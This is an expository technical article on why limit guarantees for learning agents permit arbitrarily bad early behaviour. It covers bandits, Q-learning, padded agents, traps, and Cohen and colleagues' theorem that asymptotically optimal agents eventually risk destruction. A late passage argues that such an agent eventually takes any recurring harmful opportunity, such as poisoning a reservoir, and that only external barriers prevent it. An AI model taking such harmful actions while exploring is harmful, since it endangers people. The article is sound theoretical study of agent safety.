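# Arbitrarily long bad beginnings permitted by convergence-in-the-limit guarantees for agents

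## What a guarantee of convergence in the limit says

A guarantee of convergence in the limit, or limit guarantee, is a theorem that some measure of a learning agent's error tends to zero as the number of steps grows without bound. Limit guarantees exist for programs that learn by trial and error from rewards (reinforcement learning), for idealised agents that must cope with any environment a computer could simulate, and for procedures that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. They lack a rate, meaning an explicit function that bounds the error at each finite time. Without one, the theorem is compatible with any behaviour over any finite initial period, including behaviour that does permanent damage.

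A program treats one patient per step with one of two drugs. Drug 1 cures two patients in three and drug 0 cures one in three, but the program has no data on either drug at the start. It prescribes drug 0 to its first million patients. After that, at step t, it picks a drug by tossing a fair coin with probability 1/√t, and otherwise prescribes the drug with the better cure rate so far (an untried drug counts as zero). The probabilities 1/√t add up to infinity, so with probability 1 the program tries both drugs infinitely often. By the law of large numbers, the recorded cure rates converge to 1/3 and 2/3. From some patient onward, drug 1 therefore always has the better record, and the probability that the next patient gets it tends to 1. The program thus becomes optimal in the limit, even though about 333,000 more of its first million patients would have recovered on drug 1.

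### The terms, in a two-armed bandit

Without the hospital, this is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) use the same bandit to illustrate their definitions in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, and arm 0 does so with probability 1/3; otherwise the reward is 0.

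The *environment* is whatever responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, possibly at random. In the bandit, the response depends only on the arm just pulled, and the agent observes only the reward. In general, the response can depend on anything in the past. Cohen and colleagues describe an environment that gives a reward of 1 only if the agent's latest action is the word "prime" or "composite" and correctly describes the current step number.

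A *history* is the finite record of actions, observations and rewards up to a given step. A *policy* is a rule that uses the history to choose the next action, or to give each action a probability. A learning agent is one policy, fixed from the start, and its behaviour changes only because the history grows. As Cohen and colleagues point out, a single function can behave one way on histories shorter than 100 steps and another way on longer ones. The drug program is such a function, but it switches at a million steps.

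The *value* of a policy is the expected discounted reward from a given history onward. With geometric discounting, a reward k steps ahead counts for γ^k of its face value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big]$$

Here π is the policy, ν the environment and h the history before step t. The factor 1−γ keeps the value between 0 and 1. Always pulling arm 1 has value 2/3, the highest attainable (written V*), and always pulling arm 0 has value 1/3. With γ = 0.99, rewards 459 or more steps ahead together carry less than one per cent of the weight, so the agent has a bounded effective horizon.

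Most of the theorems below concern the error V* − V, taken at the history that the agent has actually reached. This quantity looks only forward. Consider an agent that pulls arm 0 exactly a million times and arm 1 ever after. With k bad pulls still to go, its error is (1−γ^k)/3. For γ = 0.99 that is 0.333 at the outset, 0.21 with a hundred bad pulls left, 0.003 on the last of them and zero from then on. The million bad pulls leave no trace in it. (Had they broken the machine, the standard of comparison would be the best that anyone can do with a broken machine.)

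*Regret* does include past losses. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the best policy's expected undiscounted reward over the first m steps, minus that of the agent's own policy. In the bandit, this is one third of the expected number of pulls of arm 0. The agent with a million bad pulls therefore has a regret of 333,333 at step one million and at every later step, even though its error is by then zero.

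### The order of the quantifiers

Written out in full, a limit guarantee for a policy and a class of environments is this:

> For every environment in the class and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a time N such that at every step from N onward the error stays below ε.

When the environment is random, the statement holds with probability 1. N comes after the environment and the tolerance in the statement, so it may depend on both, and it may also differ between runs.

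The drug program shows all of these dependences. Once its records rank the arms correctly, it pulls arm 0 at step t with probability 1/(2√t), which makes its error about 1/(6√t). The error therefore stays above a tolerance of 0.0001 until roughly step 2.8 million. The wait before the program first tries arm 1 also varies between runs. It averages about 2,000 steps after the million bad steps, but exceeds 10,000 in about one run in 150.

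The dependence on the environment is the serious one. Suppose the class also includes, for each number k, a bandit that behaves as before until step k and then swaps its arms for good. (Leike uses families of this kind, in which each member matches a base environment until step k, when a new path opens.) The program still becomes optimal in every one of them, because the effect of the finitely many rewards from before the swap on its averages shrinks to zero. But until step k, every history has the same probability as in the bandit that never changes. If k is late, the program has by then settled on arm 1, which is right in the unchanging bandit but becomes the worse arm here at step k. N is therefore larger than k, even if k is a trillion. A theorem with a single N for the whole class would need "there is a time N" to come before "for every environment", which is a much stronger statement.

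So even a formula for N would depend on the environment, which the agent has yet to learn. A bare limit theorem does not supply such a formula; its proof shows only that some N exists. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, gives this dependence on the environment as a reason to judge general agents asymptotically, since no fixed finite time is the right one for evaluating them. It also follows that no finite record of bad behaviour, however long, can refute a limit guarantee.

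### Kinds of convergence

"The error tends to zero" can mean more than one thing when actions and rewards are random. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) introduced the two definitions that later work on general agents builds on.

A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class, its error tends to zero with probability 1. In the bandit, this means that the probability of pulling arm 1 next, given the history, tends to 1 on almost every run. This is the strictest of the definitions here, but it still allows infinitely many mistakes. The drug program satisfies it, yet with probability 1 the program pulls arm 0 infinitely many times, because the probabilities of its random trials decrease but still add up to infinity.

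Convergence *in probability* is a weaker condition: for every tolerance, the probability that the error at step t exceeds it tends to zero. If ten thousand copies of an agent run side by side, the share whose error exceeds the tolerance at step t shrinks towards zero, though any single copy may exceed it again and again. For instance, suppose an agent normally pulls arm 1, but at each step t it begins, with probability 1/t, a spell of a hundred pulls of arm 0, which it always completes. Early in a spell its error is about 0.21 (again with γ = 0.99). The chance that a late step t falls inside a spell is only about 100/t, but the spells never stop, and about fourteen are expected between the millionth step and the trillionth. Because the error lies between 0 and 1, convergence in probability is equivalent here to convergence of the expected error to zero, which the literature also calls asymptotic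 optimality *in mean*.

A policy is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the running average of its errors, from the first step to the current one, tends to zero with probability 1. In the bandit, this means the share of pulls that go to arm 0 tends to zero. Lattimore and Hutter state that such an agent can make infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as the fraction of time they take up tends to zero. One such agent pulls arm 0 a hundred times in a row starting at every step whose number is a perfect square. About a tenth of its first million pulls are bad, and about one in a thousand of its first ten billion. Its error does not converge to zero in probability, because it is certain to be 0.21 at every perfect square.

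The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose time is divided into stretches, each twice as long as the one before, and the agent wastes all of stretch j on arm 0 with probability 1/j. The chance of being in a wasted stretch tends to zero, so the error converges in probability. But infinitely many stretches are wasted, and at the end of each, arm 0 accounts for more than half of all pulls so far, which brings the running average of the error back up to about 1/6. The stretch of about a million steps that begins at step 1,048,576 is wasted in one run out of twenty.

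### The main theorems of this form

The best-known limit guarantee in reinforcement learning is for Q-learning. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) study an agent in a world with finitely many states and actions. For each state and action, the agent keeps a table entry estimating the discounted reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves the relevant entry some fraction of the way towards the reward just received plus the discount factor γ times the highest entry for the next state. Watkins and Dayan proved that every entry converges to its true value with probability 1 if rewards are bounded and if, for each entry, the fractions sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. The agent must therefore try every action in every state infinitely often. The theorem puts no condition on the starting entries, so it covers a table that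 initially ranks the actions in each state from worst to best. Nor does it guarantee that the agent chooses well, since the agent can keep taking bad actions to try everything while its table improves.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) gives an example of how slowly Q-learning can converge. The task was roulette, with 170 ways to bet a dollar and the option to walk away with nothing. Nearly all the bets lose 5.3 cents on average, and walking away is optimal. Each trial updated all 171 entries, yet after 100,000 trials (17.1 million updates) Q-learning still valued every bet between $22.63 and $22.67, so an agent choosing the highest-valued action would keep betting. These values come from using a step size of 1/n for each entry's nth update; with 1/n^0.8, the bets were still valued at about $9.60. The 1992 theorem applies equally to both schedules. *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar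 and Mansour, 2003) later showed that convergence time grows exponentially in 1/(1−γ) for the 1/n schedule, but only polynomially for slower-decaying schedules such as 1/n^0.8.

Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 results on general agents cover all deterministic environments that a computer program could simulate. They proved that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class for any computable discount function. They also proved that a weakly asymptotically optimal policy exists under geometric discounting, although no computer could run it. The proof of the first result uses an environment in which "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives nothing. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must at some point stop taking long unbroken blocks of "down". A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards a long enough block of "down" makes every further "down"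 give a reward of 1. The policy never takes such a block, so its value stays at least 1/4 below the optimum forever.

Leike notes that this impossibility holds only for deterministic policies. A randomised agent can keep exploring with a probability that tends to zero, as the drug program does, whereas a deterministic agent has to explore outright. In 2016, Leike proved that Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly draws an environment from its current beliefs and acts optimally for that environment for a while, is asymptotically optimal in mean, and gave an example in which it is not strongly asymptotically optimal. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), Cohen, Catt and Hutter achieved strong asymptotic optimality in all computable probabilistic environments with a bounded-horizon agent that explores more when it expects to learn more. Lattimore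 and Hutter had already acknowledged the drawback of working in the limit: "in practise we usually care about more immediate behaviour".

The same form of guarantee also appears in settings without rewards. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a logical inductor, a computable sequence of probability assignments to logical sentences that no efficient trading strategy can exploit for unbounded profit at bounded risk. They proved that the probability of every provable sentence tends to 1. For each such sentence and each tolerance, there is a step after which the probability stays within that tolerance of 1, but until then it can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

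## Why any finite beginning can be replaced without breaking the guarantee

The early steps can be arbitrary because changing finitely many terms of a sequence does not change its limit. Suppose x₁, x₂, x₃, … converges to L, and we replace the first N terms with other numbers. For any tolerance ε > 0, the original sequence stays within ε of L from some term M onward. The new sequence does so from term M or term N + 1, whichever comes later, so it also converges to L.

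Overwriting the first N terms also leaves the limit of the running average unchanged. It changes the running total at term N and every later term by the same amount C, the sum of the N separate changes. The average of the first n terms therefore changes by C/n, which tends to zero as n grows. If every term lies between 0 and 1, as an agent's errors do, C is at most N in size. Overwriting a million terms can then change the average by as much as 1 at the millionth term, but by no more than 0.01 at the hundred-millionth.

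In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike calls optimality in the limit a "tail event", meaning that no finite number of steps affects whether it holds, and concludes that "the agent can be arbitrarily lazy".

For a learner, however, the fact about numbers is only part of a proof. Changing x₁ does not change x₂, but changing an agent's first action changes its history, which may change its second action, and may also change the state of the environment. Replacing the first N steps could therefore, in principle, change every later error. A proof has to account for these effects, and it does so differently for predictors and for agents.

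### Predictors: ruining a logical inductor

Predictors are the easier case, because assigning a probability to a mathematical sentence does not affect whether the sentence is true. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proved that if two sequences of probability assignments agree on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is (Theorem 4.6.1, "closure under finite perturbations"). In their example, a logical inductor remains one after every probability is set to 0 on the 23rd day. The damage can last any finite number of days. A sequence is still a logical inductor if it gives "0 = 1" probability 1 and every other sentence probability 0 for its first million days, then matches a logical inductor from then on.

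The proof needs a more detailed definition of a logical inductor, and the same researchers give a compact one in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). Each day's probabilities form a finite list of sentences with numbers between 0 and 1, and unlisted sentences get 0. Each number is also the price of a share worth $1 if the sentence is true, so the sequence of daily lists is a market. A trader is a sequence of strategies, one per day, that turn the prices so far into orders to buy and sell. A theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences. On any day, the trader's holdings have a range of plausible values, one for each assignment of truth values consistent with the sentences proved so far. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader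 exploits.

Suppose a trader T exploits a market P, and an altered market P′ has the same prices as P from day N onward. We need to construct a trader T′ that exploits P′.

Running T unchanged on P′ may not work, because its strategies can refer to old prices. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader that buys a certain share every day, in an amount equal to that share's price on day 1. If that price is 0.4 in P and 0.9 in P′, the trader buys 0.9 shares a day on P′ instead of 0.4, even long after the two markets have come to agree.

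T′ is therefore a copy of T, except that wherever a strategy of T refers to a price from before day N, T′ uses a constant equal to that price in the original market P. (The proof describes this as feeding the trader "false reports".) Each of the finitely many days before N has a finite list of prices, so the constants fit into a finite table and T′ still runs in polynomial time. On every day, T′ places the same orders in P′ as T does in P.

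From day N onward, T and T′ buy and sell the same shares at the same prices. Before day N they trade the same shares at different prices, but two prices between $0 and $1 differ by at most $1. If T trades 500 shares before day N, the two traders' profits differ by a fixed sum of at most $500, on every later day and under every assignment of truth values. Since T's profits have a lower bound but no upper bound, the same is true of T′'s profits, so T′ exploits P′. The same argument works with the markets exchanged, which proves the theorem.

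A trader can make money from the ruined days. If every price is 0, for example, it can get a thousand shares for free and collect $1,000 once the theorem prover proves the corresponding sentences. But there are only finitely many such days, and exploitation requires profits that grow without limit.

Because of the theorem, every desirable property that Garrabrant and colleagues derive from the definition of a logical inductor also holds for a market with a ruined beginning. That includes properties intended to improve on mere convergence. They object, for example, that a reasoner whose beliefs become consistent only in the limit could give 100 per cent to both "this program outputs 0 on input 7" and "this program outputs 1 on input 7" until it has run the program. Their remedy is a theorem about an infinite sequence of sets of claims, where exactly one claim in each set is true and a fast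 program can write the sets down. The probabilities that the market gives on day n to the claims in the nth set have a sum that tends to 1 as n grows. This is an improvement, since day n may come long before anyone could run the nth computation, but the guarantee still holds only in the limit. A logical inductor may give both claims about input 7 a probability of 100 per cent on every day up to the millionth, including day 7.

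A finite beginning can also be replaced with a better one. To prove a later theorem about conditional probabilities, Garrabrant and colleagues show that a certain price is too low on only finitely many days, reset it to 1 on those days, and continue the proof with the corrected market.

### Agents: starting a fresh copy

An agent's early actions change the world it later has to act in, so the construction for agents uses a restart, not just a table of constants. Let π be a policy that is asymptotically optimal in some class of environments. The *padded agent* plays any actions for N steps, including the worst ones available. At step N + 1 it starts a copy of π with an empty history and the clock at 1, and follows it forever.

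Two conditions make the padded agent asymptotically optimal in the same class:

1. The class contains every environment as it stands after a finite history. If μ is in the class and h is a history that can occur in μ, then the class also contains μ_h, the environment that responds from its first step as μ responds after h.
2. Discounting is geometric, so the weight of a reward depends only on how many steps ahead it lies.

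To see why, take any μ in the class and let h be the history of the N padded steps. After h, the fresh copy is in the same position as a new agent in μ_h. It sees the same observations and rewards with the same probabilities. By the second condition, the rewards ahead also have the same weights on the copy's clock as on the padded agent's. Hence, for any further history h′,

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(hh') - V^{\text{padded}}_{\mu}(hh') = V^{*}_{\mu_h}(h') - V^{\pi}_{\mu_h}(h').$$

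The padded agent's error at step N + k equals the error of π at step k in the environment μ_h. μ_h is in the class by the first condition, so the guarantee for π applies and the error tends to zero.

If the guarantee for π is strong asymptotic optimality, this happens with probability 1 after each possible h. With finitely many actions and observations and rational rewards, there are only countably many histories of length N, so the exceptional runs, which have probability zero after each history, also have probability zero overall. Convergence in mean also carries over, because the expected error at step N + k is a weighted average of errors that each tend to zero and never exceed 1. For weak asymptotic optimality, the N padded steps add at most N to the sum of the errors, so their contribution to the average error tends to zero as the number of steps grows.

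Each condition rules out cases where replacing the beginning would break the guarantee. Suppose the class consists of one environment, which pays 1 for "left" on odd steps and for "right" on even steps. The policy "left on odd steps, right on even steps" is optimal there. If it is padded with a single step, the fresh copy starts at step 2, counts it as step 1 and goes left, so it stays out of phase forever and earns nothing. After one step, the environment pays for "right" first, and the class does not contain an environment that does this. If it did, any policy with the guarantee would have to work out the phase from the rewards, and a fresh copy of that policy started at step 2 would work it out too.

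An agent that counts rewards only on odd steps, with weights 1/2, 0, 1/8, 0, 1/32 and so on, shows why the second condition is needed. Its environment is a lever that pays 1 when pulled but then needs one step to recharge, so it never pays twice in a row. Pulling only on odd steps is optimal, whether or not the lever starts out charged. With one step of padding, the copy's odd steps become the even steps of the whole run. The copy then collects every reward on a step with zero weight, and its error never falls below 1/4. The class contains the lever in both its states, so the first condition holds and the failure comes from the discounting alone.

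Geometric discounting works, and so do some other discount functions. Lattimore and Hutter consider one with weight 1/(t(t+1)) at step t, under which half of the weight remaining at step t falls on the next t steps. After a million steps of padding, when a copy is at its own step 100, half of its remaining weight falls on the next 100 steps, while half of the padded agent's falls on roughly the next million. But the ratio of these two horizons tends to 1 as the copy's step count grows, and the guarantee still holds.

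The copy has to be fresh because an ordinary guarantee covers only the histories that a policy produces by itself. A policy could be designed to pull the worse arm forever if its record contained an action it would never have taken. Its guarantee would still hold, because a record it produced by itself would never contain such an action, but it would fail permanently if it inherited the record of the padded steps. Lattimore and Hutter contrast asymptotic optimality with a stronger property called *self-optimising*, which requires convergence on every infinite history, whoever chose the actions. A self-optimising policy would need no fresh copy. Their own weakly asymptotically optimal policy lacks even the averaged version of this property, because it has to choose its own exploratory actions.

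The first condition holds for the largest classes in this literature. If a program computes an environment, another program can compute that environment after the history h by storing h as a constant and responding as though h had already happened. The class of all computable probabilistic environments is therefore closed in the required sense. Cohen and colleagues built Inq, their strongly asymptotically optimal agent, for this class. With geometric discounting, an agent that takes the worst available action for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and then starts Inq has the same guarantee as Inq in this class.

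The padding may also slow down what follows. Inq's prior favours environments with short programs, and adding a long and eventful beginning may make the environment's shortest program much longer. If that program grows by 1,000 bits, the starting weight of the true environment falls by a factor of more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but the theorem requires only that this weight be above zero.

### A million bad pulls

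The two-armed bandit satisfies the first condition because it is the same bandit after any history. The agent from the earlier example pulls the worse arm for the first 1,000,000 steps and the better arm from then on.

| Step | Total regret | Average regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 333,333 | 0.3333 |
| 10,000,000 | 333,333 | 0.0333 |
| 100,000,000 | 333,333 | 0.0033 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 333,333 | 0.0003 |

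Average regret falls only because the number of steps grows. At step 1,000,000 the agent has the highest average regret the bandit allows. By step 100,000,000 its average regret is one per cent of that, although it has recovered none of the lost reward.

This agent needs to know which arm is better. If it doesn't, a new learner can take over at step 1,000,001, such as the drug program without its million bad steps. By step 100,000,000, the new learner's random tests have added about 3,300 to the total regret, and the average is 0.0034 instead of 0.0033. Restarting the step count helps because the new learner begins testing at once instead of waiting about 2,000 steps, as the original program did.

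Leike uses the same calculation in a general proof that asymptotic optimality in mean makes average regret go to zero, provided the environment allows recovery from early mistakes and the discount function is well behaved. Leike picks a time t₀ after which the agent does well, assigns the maximum regret of 1 to each of the first t₀ steps, and divides the total by the number of steps m. The first t₀ steps therefore contribute t₀/m to the bound, regardless of what the agent did during them.

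N can be any finite number, not just a million. A bandit agent could pull the worse arm for its first billion steps and still be asymptotically optimal. Someone who ran it for only a billion steps would never see it pull the better arm.

### The objection that nobody would build it

No engineer would write a million bad pulls into a program on purpose, so the padded agent can look like a trick with no bearing on real ones. As a forecast of how real agents behave, it would indeed be worthless. Its job is to test an inference: this agent is asymptotically optimal, so it will soon behave well. The padded agent satisfies the premise and violates the conclusion. Anyone who makes the inference about an ordinary agent must therefore be relying on something else, which is true of the ordinary agent and false of the padded one. Perhaps the algorithm tries both arms within its first few steps, or has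 done well in trials. Perhaps someone has proved a bound on its regret with explicit constants. (A rate in big-O form would not be enough, since its unstated constant can absorb the padding.)

If this further knowledge concerns only the first N steps, we can't use the limit theorem to infer anything more about those steps. This is because, under the two conditions above, a fresh copy of an asymptotically optimal agent can take over after any N steps of behaviour, and the guarantee still holds.

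The reply is weaker when the further knowledge concerns the whole algorithm. Someone may know that a program applies one rule at every step and has no clause that switches its behaviour at a preset time. A proof of convergence can then be informative, because a rule that works late may have to work early as well. How informative it is depends on the rule, and the padding argument can't be used to determine it. Simplicity alone is too weak a requirement, since "for the first 10¹⁰⁰ steps, pull arm 0" is a very short clause. Even without padding, the wait can be long, as Q-learning at roulette showed. But the padding argument gives no reason to expect a bad start from any particular agent, since the same construction can put a million expert moves in front of a learner and the guarantee would still hold.

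Lattimore and Hutter face a similar charge of contrivance, this time about the environment. They prove that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable deterministic environments. For any such policy, they use its program to build an environment that gives a reward of 0 for the action the policy takes and 1 for any other action. They point out that this environment is about as complex as the policy itself, and that it would be a problem in an adversarial world, which ours generally does not appear to be. This is a sensible defence of computable agents, but it rests on a belief about the world that has to be supported separately from any theorem about the class of environments.

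Statisticians have long relied on limit results. The essay *The Puzzle of Asymptotic Argument* accepts that these results logically imply nothing about finite data sets, but notes that they often seem to match how methods perform on such data. It suggests treating a limit result as a model of the finite case that keeps what one hopes are the important features and drops the rest. The central limit theorem, for instance, models the average of a finite sample as approximately normal. This is a fair reason to use limit theorems as a guide to familiar methods. But an estimator that returns 0 until it has a million data points, and the sample average thereafter, has the same limiting distribution as the sample average. The normal approximation that works for the sample average is useless for this estimator on smaller samples, and one can discover this only by examining the estimator or trying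 it on a finite sample.

Researchers studying general agents follow the same practice. Besides giving a proof, Cohen and colleagues tested Inq in small grid worlds against agents that are only weakly asymptotically optimal. They note that in Markov decision processes, where the current state and action fix the probabilities of what comes next, several standard ways of exploring already achieve asymptotic optimality, including choosing at random now and then, favouring actions with uncertain rewards, and Thompson sampling. They recommend using regret bounds to distinguish between such methods in processes where the agent can always return to earlier states, but they had not yet derived these bounds for Inq.

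## Early actions that cannot be undone

A bandit agent can waste a million pulls and still do well later, because the machine is the same afterwards. Some other environments contain *traps*, which are situations that the agent cannot leave and in which less reward is attainable than before. In the paper that introduced Inq, Cohen and colleagues imagine an agent that destroys itself on its first step and gets a reward of 0 from then on. That agent is asymptotically optimal, because no other policy could get more reward after that step.

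A trap lowers both the agent's value and the best value attainable from inside the trap, so the gap between them closes. Lattimore and Hutter noted when they proposed their definitions that an agent that deliberately walked into an inescapable "hell" would count as optimal. They thought learning algorithms could not avoid this problem wherever traps exist. Regret, by contrast, keeps growing while the agent stays in the trap, because the best policy from the start would have avoided it.

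### Two environments and one decision

In environment 1, taking action A on the first step gives the agent a reward of 0 at every step forever, and taking action B gives it a reward of 1 instead. In environment 2, the two actions are swapped. Nothing the agent does later can change its reward. Leike uses this example, from Hutter, in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*.

| First action | Regret after m steps, environment 1 | Regret after m steps, environment 2 | Error from step 2 on |
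|---|---|---|---|
| A | m | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | m | 0 |
| A or B by a fair coin | m/2 | m/2 | 0 |

A policy that chooses A first with probability p has an expected regret of pm in environment 1 and (1−p)m in environment 2. These add up to m, so every policy has an expected regret of at least m/2, or 1/2 per step, in at least one of the two environments. Yet every policy is asymptotically optimal in both, with an error of exactly zero from step 2 onward.

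Adding a convergence rate to the guarantee would not solve this problem. "Zero from step 2, in every environment of the class" is as fast and as uniform as a rate can be, yet an agent that never earns anything can satisfy it. In the bandit, the average regret of the agent with a million bad pulls shrank as the run went on, whereas an agent that picks the wrong sink has an average regret of 1 at every step.

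A cleverer learner would do no better, because it has no history to learn from when it has to choose. Leike calls a class of environments learnable if some algorithm has sublinear regret in all of them, meaning that its average regret per step tends to zero. The two environments, with only one decision each, already form an unlearnable class. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of a research programme on the mathematics of agents, notes that any class containing both is also unlearnable, including the class of all computable environments. It adds that the problem is especially acute among several agents, because other agents have memories. If nobody can erase those memories, no agent can return the others to the state they were in before it acted.

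A real agent usually has some evidence about which action is safe, such as a label on the poison. If that evidence justifies giving environment 1 a probability of 99 per cent, the agent will choose B and expect to lose only 0.01 per step. That figure is an average over the two environments, and the agent still loses everything in environment 2. The label protects it in environment 1, and the agent had that label before its first step.

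### Why the guarantee makes the agent try everything

Limit guarantees permit an agent to fall into a trap. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and colleagues proved a stronger result. If an agent is guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal over a large enough class of environments, then, under an assumption about the true environment, it will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

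Suppose the bandit has a third lever that gives no reward. Each pull has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the machine so that no lever ever gives a reward again. An agent that knew this would never pull the lever. Now suppose the class also contains, for each number n, a machine that behaves identically until the nth pull of the third lever, after which the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step.

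An agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal on all of these machines will, with probability 1, keep returning to the third lever of the original machine until it wrecks the machine. Suppose instead that, with positive probability, the agent pulled the lever five times, found the machine still intact, and never pulled it again. This would have the same probability on the machine where the sixth pull opens the jackpot, since the two machines behave alike up to that pull. The best attainable value on the jackpot machine is 1 at every step, but the agent's own value would settle at no more than 2/3, because on such runs the chance that it ever makes a sixth pull tends to zero. Its error would then stay near 1/3 or above forever, which the guarantee rules out. The same argument applies to any other number of pulls.

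Cohen and colleagues' theorem replaces the lever with any course of action and the wreck with any event. It uses these terms:

- A *context* is a set of finite histories, such as those that end with a pull of arm 1. It is decidable if a program can always tell whether a history belongs to it.
- An *event* is a set of infinite histories, such as those in which the machine breaks at some point.
- An event is *accessible infinitely often* if there are a decidable context that occurs infinitely often, a computable deterministic policy, a number of steps k and a probability ε > 0 such that, whenever the context occurs, following the policy for k steps would cause the event with probability greater than ε. Otherwise the event *becomes inaccessible*.

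They also need the *No Heaven assumption*: with probability 1, the values attained in the true environment do not come arbitrarily close to 1, the value of maximal reward for ever. The theorem is then:

> If the true environment satisfies the No Heaven assumption and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then for any event, with probability 1, the event happens or becomes inaccessible.

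Most of the proof establishes a "Try Everything" lemma. For any decidable context that keeps recurring, any computable policy and any number m, the agent follows that policy for m steps from that context infinitely often. For m = 1, this is the jackpot argument. For longer plans, the proof is by induction. If the agent completes the first m−1 steps infinitely often but the whole plan only n−1 times, then in an environment where the nth completion opens a jackpot, it is one step from the jackpot infinitely often. It never takes that step, so its error in that environment does not tend to zero. The environment is computable because the policy and the context are, so the guarantee applies to it, which is a contradiction.

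To prove the theorem, suppose an event is accessible infinitely often. The agent then infinitely often carries out the plan that risks it. After n attempts that do not overlap, the probability that the event has still not happened is at most (1−ε)^n, which tends to zero as n grows. If ε is one in a thousand, this bound is about 0.00005 after 10,000 attempts.

The paper's title comes from applying this to the event "the agent gets destroyed". Leike had already drawn the same conclusion informally, reasoning that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap because any of them might contain treasure. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, provided the opportunities take up a positive share of all steps in the long run. A chance of destruction that arises only at steps numbered by perfect squares would not qualify, since such an agent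 can ignore a vanishing fraction of its steps.

### How far the theorem reaches

The No Heaven assumption is mild. It holds on the machine with three levers, where no policy has a value above 2/3. Infinitely many rewards of 1 violate it only if near-maximal rewards fill most of the agent's effective horizon. It holds even when a designer tries to violate it by giving a reward of 1 for every outcome that is good enough, provided the agent keeps failing at a steady rate. An agent that succeeds on 99 steps out of 100, for example, has a value of only about 0.99. If the assumption fails, an agent already collecting near-maximal rewards could stop exploring without losing its guarantee. Cohen and colleagues remark that this would basically amount to freezing its policy. They also note that their results hold for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without the assumption.

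No computer can run the kind of agent the theorem describes. Inq is incomputable, and its inventors observed in 2019 that no computable policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. But the proof needs far fewer environments. A computable program can pull the third lever at step t with probability 1/t and otherwise pull arm 1. This program is strongly asymptotically optimal on the original machine and all its jackpot variants, and it wrecks the original with probability 1. Its designer can avoid this by excluding the jackpots in advance, so that the program can leave the lever alone, but then the knowledge that the lever is worthless comes from the designer rather than from learning.

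The theorem is itself a limit result, so it does not determine when the disaster happens. The program just described pulls the third lever about 28 times in its first trillion steps, after which the machine is still intact with probability 97 per cent. That probability does not fall to one half until about step 10³⁰¹. An event that happens with probability 1 can therefore be very unlikely to happen within the lifetime of the universe. An agent has to explore more than this in the class of all computable environments, because trials with probability 1/t would almost entirely miss an opportunity that arose only on steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. How much sooner the extra exploration leads to disaster depends on the agent and on the traps.

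Cohen and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence about finite times. They placed Inq, Thompson sampling and BayesExp (an agent that explores in bursts when it expects to learn enough) in a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had a probability of 0.2 of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The agents initially assigned equal probabilities to a cell being a trap, a wall, a reward dispenser or empty. They explored until they fell into a trap, and over 20 runs they did worse than an agent that left its exploring to a mentor who knew where the traps were. But traps were common in this grid, so the results don't show how long such agents would last where traps are rare.

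The word "incapacitated" in the title is harder to defend than the theorem. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world that can no longer reach any state of destruction must have lost a great deal of ability. They point out that mental hospitals know even a pen gives people the capacity to destroy themselves. They concede that destruction, under a fixed definition, could also become inaccessible for "esoteric reasons".

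An outcome can become inaccessible for ordinary reasons, as a fall does when someone fences off a cliff. Suppose the third lever wears in with use, so that its first pull wrecks the machine with probability 1/4, its second with probability 1/8, its third with 1/16, and so on. Then the machine survives infinitely many pulls with probability 0.58. On those runs the wreck becomes inaccessible, because the risk in any plan of fixed length eventually drops below every ε. Yet the agent has lost no ability, and the other two levers work as before.

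The theorem covers any event, including harm to other people, such as the agent poisoning a reservoir. Everybody wants this event to become inaccessible, but the theorem implies that the agent's restraint cannot ensure that. If the opportunity keeps coming back, the agent eventually takes it. Only something that removes the opportunity, such as a lock on the reservoir or a loss of the agent's powers, can prevent the poisoning for good.

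### Environments that allow recovery

Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes traps by assumption. The usual assumption is *ergodicity*, which Cohen and colleagues describe as the condition that, under a suitable policy, the agent can get from every state to every other with probability 1. Leike uses a condition stated in terms of value. An environment μ is *recoverable* if

$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^{*}}_{\mu}\big[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big]\Big|\to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

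where π* is the optimal policy. One agent behaves optimally for t−1 steps. Another follows any policy π, perhaps the worst there is, for t−1 steps and only then starts to behave optimally. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their prospects at step t vanishes as t grows. The two-armed bandit is recoverable, because the best attainable value is 2/3 after every history. In the example with two sinks, the difference is 1 for ever.

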